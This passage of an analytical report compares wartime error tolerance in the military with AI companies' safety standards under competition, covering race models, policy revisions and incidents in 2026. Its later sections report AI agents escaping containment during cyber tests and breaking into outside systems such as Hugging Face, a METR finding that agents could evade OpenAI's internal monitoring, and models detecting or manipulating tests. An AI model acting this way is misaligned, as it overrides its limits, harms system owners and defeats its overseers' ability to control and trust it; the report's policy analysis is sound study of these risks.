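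Anthropic did not give way, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military contracts. The Arms Control Association calls the government's measures against the company unprecedented. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked some of the measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation. The lawsuits concerned the government's power to punish a supplier, so the judges did not have to decide whether the models were reliable.

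Trump's June order went further in the Pentagon's direction. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the order's policies, unless they grant a temporary waiver. A supplier that doubts its model's reliability therefore has to refuse to sell it. If the supplier discovers a dangerous fault after the sale, it needs approval for any major correction, which could delay the fix unless officials respond quickly.

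Whether an autonomous weapon is reliable enough also depends on where it operates. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated enemy movement at one location. He authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but cannot replace human judgment in close ground combat.

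His own story is an example of human error, so it does not show that people make fewer mistakes than machines would. His distinction between settings is plausible, but he may be too optimistic about the sky and sea, where the Vincennes, the Patriot batteries and the Gettysburg all fired at friendly or civilian aircraft.

### Changed standards, unknown error rates

The Pentagon's recent decisions affect the four points at which institutions accept error to very different degrees.

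| Acceptance decision | Change in 2025 and 2026 | What outsiders still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Performance requirements | Quick delivery of new models becomes a primary buying criterion | Any maximum error rate |
| Testing | DOT&E loses staff, and a board may waive requirements that are not in statute | Which tests the board has waived |
| Rules for firing | Trump orders a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 | The new text |
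| Judging mistakes | A Senate committee proposes a record of failures and near misses | How many there have been |

The January memorandum mainly concerns requirements and testing. In it, Hegseth accepted errors of unknown frequency, as the Navy did when it approved early production of its Mode 5 equipment. He did not tell crews to fire on weaker evidence, and the memorandum does not raise the number of civilian deaths that a commander may accept.

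No public data show that error rates have changed as a result, and the Pentagon has published no error rates from before January 2026 to compare its AI systems against now. The public evidence does not link the memorandum to the attack on the school at Minab or to the friendly-fire losses of 2026.

Even a complete count of mistakes could hide a higher tolerance for risk, because AI models are improving quickly. The Pentagon could accept more risk and still make fewer errors than it did with older software. To separate the effect of better models from the effect of accepting more risk, testers would have to run the old and new models on the same cases, then check whether the tests the Pentagon skipped would have caught the remaining errors. DOT&E would be a natural choice for that work, if it still has the staff.

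## Safety standards at AI companies under competition

AI companies write many of their own rules on how safe a model must be before they train or release it. They also compete to build the most capable models, and a company that waits for better safeguards may fall behind one that does not. If pressure of any kind, not only war, makes institutions tolerate more error, these rules should loosen as competition grows. Researchers have explained in theory how a race could have this effect. The companies' published rules and their responses to accidents in 2026 allow a first comparison of that theory with practice.

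### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

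A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much a team can gain by reducing safety. When µ is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that a small reduction in safety rarely changes who wins.

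Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, neither of which knows its own or its rival's capability. Suppose both choose a safety of 0.8, so each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.008. It also becomes 0.01 less likely to succeed in the half of races it would have won anyway, which costs it 0.005. Cutting safety therefore pays. The rival reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until the gain equals the loss:

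0.01 × s × e / µ = 0.01 / n

**s = µ / (e × n)** = 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.5

Each team still wins half the time, but the chance of a disaster is now 50 percent, when it would have been zero if both had chosen complete safety. Each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. A crew that lowers its firing threshold under attack may reduce its own side's total losses, but in this race both teams end up worse off even though each makes the best choice available to it.

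The result changes when every team knows the others' capabilities. The strongest team then wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can choose. Suppose it leads by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If the runner-up stays behind, its payoff is s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ / e, so at an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.1 can choose a safety of at most 0.1 without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. The table applies the formulas to a few cases.

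| Chance of a disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race to build AI, adding teams usually increases the danger, and reducing enmity between teams always lowers it. The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Adding teams can reduce the risk if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. The model's percentages depend on arbitrary values for the importance of capability (µ) and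 the level of enmity (e), so they are not forecasts.

### Can rivals agree to stop?

The teams in this model choose their safety level once and never see what the others do, whereas real companies watch each other for years. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange from January 2026, in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

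In their model, two firms keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. A firm earns more when it is ahead, but further progress by the leader raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If its rival stands still, a firm will continue as long as:

**percentage gain in its future profits > added risk of disaster**

If another month of work would raise a firm's future profits by 3 percent and carry a 1 percent risk of disaster, the firm continues. Once the risk exceeds the gain, it prefers to stop, provided its rival stops too. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past this point, although they may go further than a monopolist would. If they find out too slowly, both may race forever, which makes a disaster certain. The same happens if each firm strongly suspects that its rival would not stop under any circumstances.

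This is compatible with the finding that information is dangerous, because the two models concern different information. Learning that a rival is close behind gives a company a reason to hurry, while learning that the rival has stopped gives it a reason to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh found that even the second kind of information can backfire, because when trust is moderate, faster monitoring can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

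Other models predict worse outcomes. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be, because a player who expects a rival to go ahead cannot avoid the disaster by holding back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed.

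Better safety technology can also lead to more risk-taking. Suppose a developer can release a cautious version of a system with a 2 percent risk of disaster or a more powerful version with a 20 percent risk, and chooses the cautious one. If engineers then halve the risk of the powerful version, the developer may switch to it, raising the risk of disaster from 2 to 10 percent. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe call this risk compensation in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races between states. In their model, a state slightly behind a bitter enemy may cut corners to catch up, but one that is far behind does not.

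### Scharre's objections

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), thinks "arms race" is the wrong description. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the US defense budget and called the rivalry with China an "adoption competition", won by whichever organisation learns to use the technology. He had already argued in CNAS's *Artificial intelligence arms race does not exist* (2021) that what matters is using the technology better than adversaries do.

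The budget figure is a good reason to doubt that armed forces are racing to outspend each other on AI. It is much less relevant to AI companies, which build the most advanced models, because the Pentagon's budget does not measure their spending.

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, still warned that competitors who merely believe they are in an arms race may cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. The models support this warning, because in them a team chooses its level of safety based on what it expects its rivals to do. Describing the competition as a race can therefore help cause one, since two cautious companies that each believe the other is reckless can end up with the standards of two reckless companies.

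### What the military cases predict

If companies behave like armed forces under attack, they would likely loosen their standards when a rival gains on them, as US captains became more willing to fire after the attack on the Stark. They would likely also spend less time on testing and keep the exceptions they made under pressure after the pressure had passed. They would likely correct faults fastest when the harm was visible and fell on the institution itself, as it did when Patriot crews shot down allied pilots.

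*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the prediction about rivals. Pairs of participants raced under identical rules. Unsafe actions brought a larger immediate reward and faster progress, but raised the chance of a setback if the participant who took them won or tied. Participants who fell behind took more risks. The setback affected only the person who had taken the risk, so the experiment does not show how people in a race treat dangers to everyone else.

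### Clauses about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets it reduce the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

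These conditions require OpenAI to stay more careful than the least careful developer, but the difference could be small. The condition on overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because each company may consider its own contribution too small to matter. If five companies each add half a percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, together they add 2.5 points.

Anthropic went further and dropped a safety commitment on 24 February 2026. In the first version of its safety policy, published in 2023, it had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. One executive said that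 unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains promises that depend on what rivals do. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

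| | All close rivals have strong safeguards | Some close rival has weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly in the lead | Not applicable, as there are no close rivals | Not applicable, as there are no close rivals |
| Rivals close behind or ahead | Will delay until it matches them | No promise to delay |

Anthropic promises that when it is clearly in the lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Its commitments do not cover a close race against a careless rival, where the race models predict the most danger. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not commit to doing so.

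The two companies also place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival is careless. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. When the evidence is unclear, OpenAI must therefore keep its safeguards, while Anthropic can choose whether to delay. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic separately promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do.

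Anthropic had a serious reason for the change. If a careful company pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do research on the best models. This argument assumes that rivals would not pause too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that is correct when trust is low, but when trust is high, a visible stop by one firm leads the other to stop. By giving up its promise, Anthropic made it harder for rivals to predict that it would stop.

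Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Its defenders can reply that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Either way, the revision is unusually direct evidence of a changed standard, because the company published both versions and named competition as a reason. It does not quite fit the prediction, because Anthropic was preparing for a careless rival to pull ahead, a situation it wrote had "not yet arisen".

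### Is testing getting shorter?

AI companies do not publish comparable figures for how long they test each model, and there is little other public evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023.

A shorter safety review can be as good as a longer one. OpenAI's framework uses quick automated tests for every model it covers, followed by slower investigations with human experts if the results call for them. The experts' work is harder to speed up, particularly when it involves laboratory experiments or people trying to get around a model's safeguards, so a tight deadline would do the most harm at that stage.

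In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, which looks like a relaxation. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. That is plausible, and a military force would probably learn more from five realistic exercises than from ten careless ones. But outsiders would need the results of both the frequent and the thorough assessments to check Anthropic's explanation.

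In 2025 OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, a change Fortune described as making tests for political disinformation voluntary. OpenAI said such risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. It did not mention competition, so the change is poor evidence that competition is lowering safety standards.

### Exceptions without an end date

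Nobody can yet test whether exceptions made under commercial competition will outlast it, because the competition has not ended. It also lacks the known end date that a war usually has, after which people can ask a commander why a wartime order is still in force.

The policies give some reason for concern because they let the companies relax precautions when competition tightens but do not automatically restore them. OpenAI set no condition for restoring its safeguards if a careless rival later improved. Anthropic promises to delay only while it leads, and it set no end date for its decision to drop the unconditional pause.

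The companies change their rules often, sometimes making them stricter and sometimes looser. Anthropic revised the new policy four times between February and July 2026. In April it said it might pause even when it had not promised to, and it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports. In July it stopped giving the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees.

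### After the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests, according to *Sovereign Agents*, a study by Ben Hayum of CNAS. OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication.

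It also admitted that it had not monitored all training and testing in which models used tools. Under its new rules, staff who receive the most serious type of alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and are otherwise expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. With a fixed amount of computing power, the company could therefore do about 17 percent less of that work, which is a substantial loss in a race.

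The speed only partly fits the prediction about visible harm, because the direct victim was Hugging Face, not OpenAI. But Hugging Face could complain publicly, and other technology companies and customers could see what had happened, so OpenAI's reputation was at stake. Families in Gaza had no comparable influence over the army that bombed them.

OpenAI would have had to tighten some controls even without the breach, because its framework already required stronger safeguards for models with "Critical" ability in cybersecurity, the framework's highest level. On 7 August the company had concluded that its upcoming model Astra might reach that level. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

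By contrast, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. OpenAI still continued to add requirements. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company argued that developers should have to document the safety of each advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

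*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but someone had misconfigured the test and left them connected to the internet. They discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. As in the shootdown by the Gettysburg, whose crew believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, a false belief about the base rate caused much of the harm.

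### Letting outsiders in

The clearest evidence against the wartime pattern is that the companies have given outsiders more access as competition has intensified. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, similar agreements with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

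In October, the outside evaluator METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that an AI agent could have avoided OpenAI's internal monitoring in several ways, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI's August statement had described the most advanced of those runs as a focus of its earlier monitoring. The two accounts may refer to different systems or dates, but the disagreement shows why a company's own description of its safeguards is not enough.

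Anthropic's policy also provides for outside experts, who must have no financial interest in the company, to review its risk reports. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a report. By contrast, in 1991 the Army let the Patriot's own program office score the system's success.

These arrangements remain voluntary, and a company under more pressure could end them. The assessors have access, but none of them can stop a release. Still, a company that wanted to avoid learning its error rate would be unlikely to invite assessors who publish what they find.

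### The exchange on capability limits

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI companies slow down together. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that the limits could be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that on average gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight.

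A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would loosen as confidence in safety grew, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). They did not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the first check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI also said that its own pause had hurt its competitive position.

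On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also argued that using it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. If he is right, a limit on perplexity alone would encourage the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August.

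None of this fits an institution that simply accepts more risk as its rivals advance. But so far there is only a proposal and a reply, and each company would benefit from a measure that restrained its competitors more than itself. The race models also suggest caution about publishing capability figures, which may speed up the race if they show only that the leaders are close together. The figures would help more if they let each company quickly verify that the others had stopped at an agreed limit.

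### Where the comparison fails

The Stark's crew had minutes before a missile hit them. An AI company that delays a model by a month may lose customers, staff or influence, and the public may wait longer for useful technology. These losses seldom justify tolerating as much error as an incoming missile would. The risks of delay come closer to those the Stark faced only if the company is right that a less careful rival would otherwise build something catastrophic.

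Most people whom an AI model could harm have no connection with its developer, whereas sailors and pilots belong to the force that sets the firing rules. Competition also lets a company profit from an early release while outsiders bear much of the harm, so the company has a reason to undervalue their losses even if its managers mean well. The race model leaves out this incentive, because in it a disaster is as bad for the winner as for everyone else.

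AI companies also get less reliable feedback. The Patriot crews learned within hours that they had hit friendly aircraft, but a company may never learn that its model gave dangerous help to a user or inserted a hidden flaw into a program. Testing a model can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure, which was not a problem with proximity fuzes. Anthropic warns that models may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

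The most serious difference is that some errors might be permanent. The Navy could correct its torpedoes because it still had submarines, crews and time. Suppose that each release of a very advanced model carried a 1 percent chance of an irreversible catastrophe. After 30 releases, there would be a 74 percent chance that no catastrophe had occurred, and the developers might take the clean record as proof of safety. It would show only that the risk was probably below 10 percent per release, by the rule of three. Releasing first and correcting later would not work for errors of this kind, so developers have to learn what they can from smaller failures, such as the break-ins of 2026.
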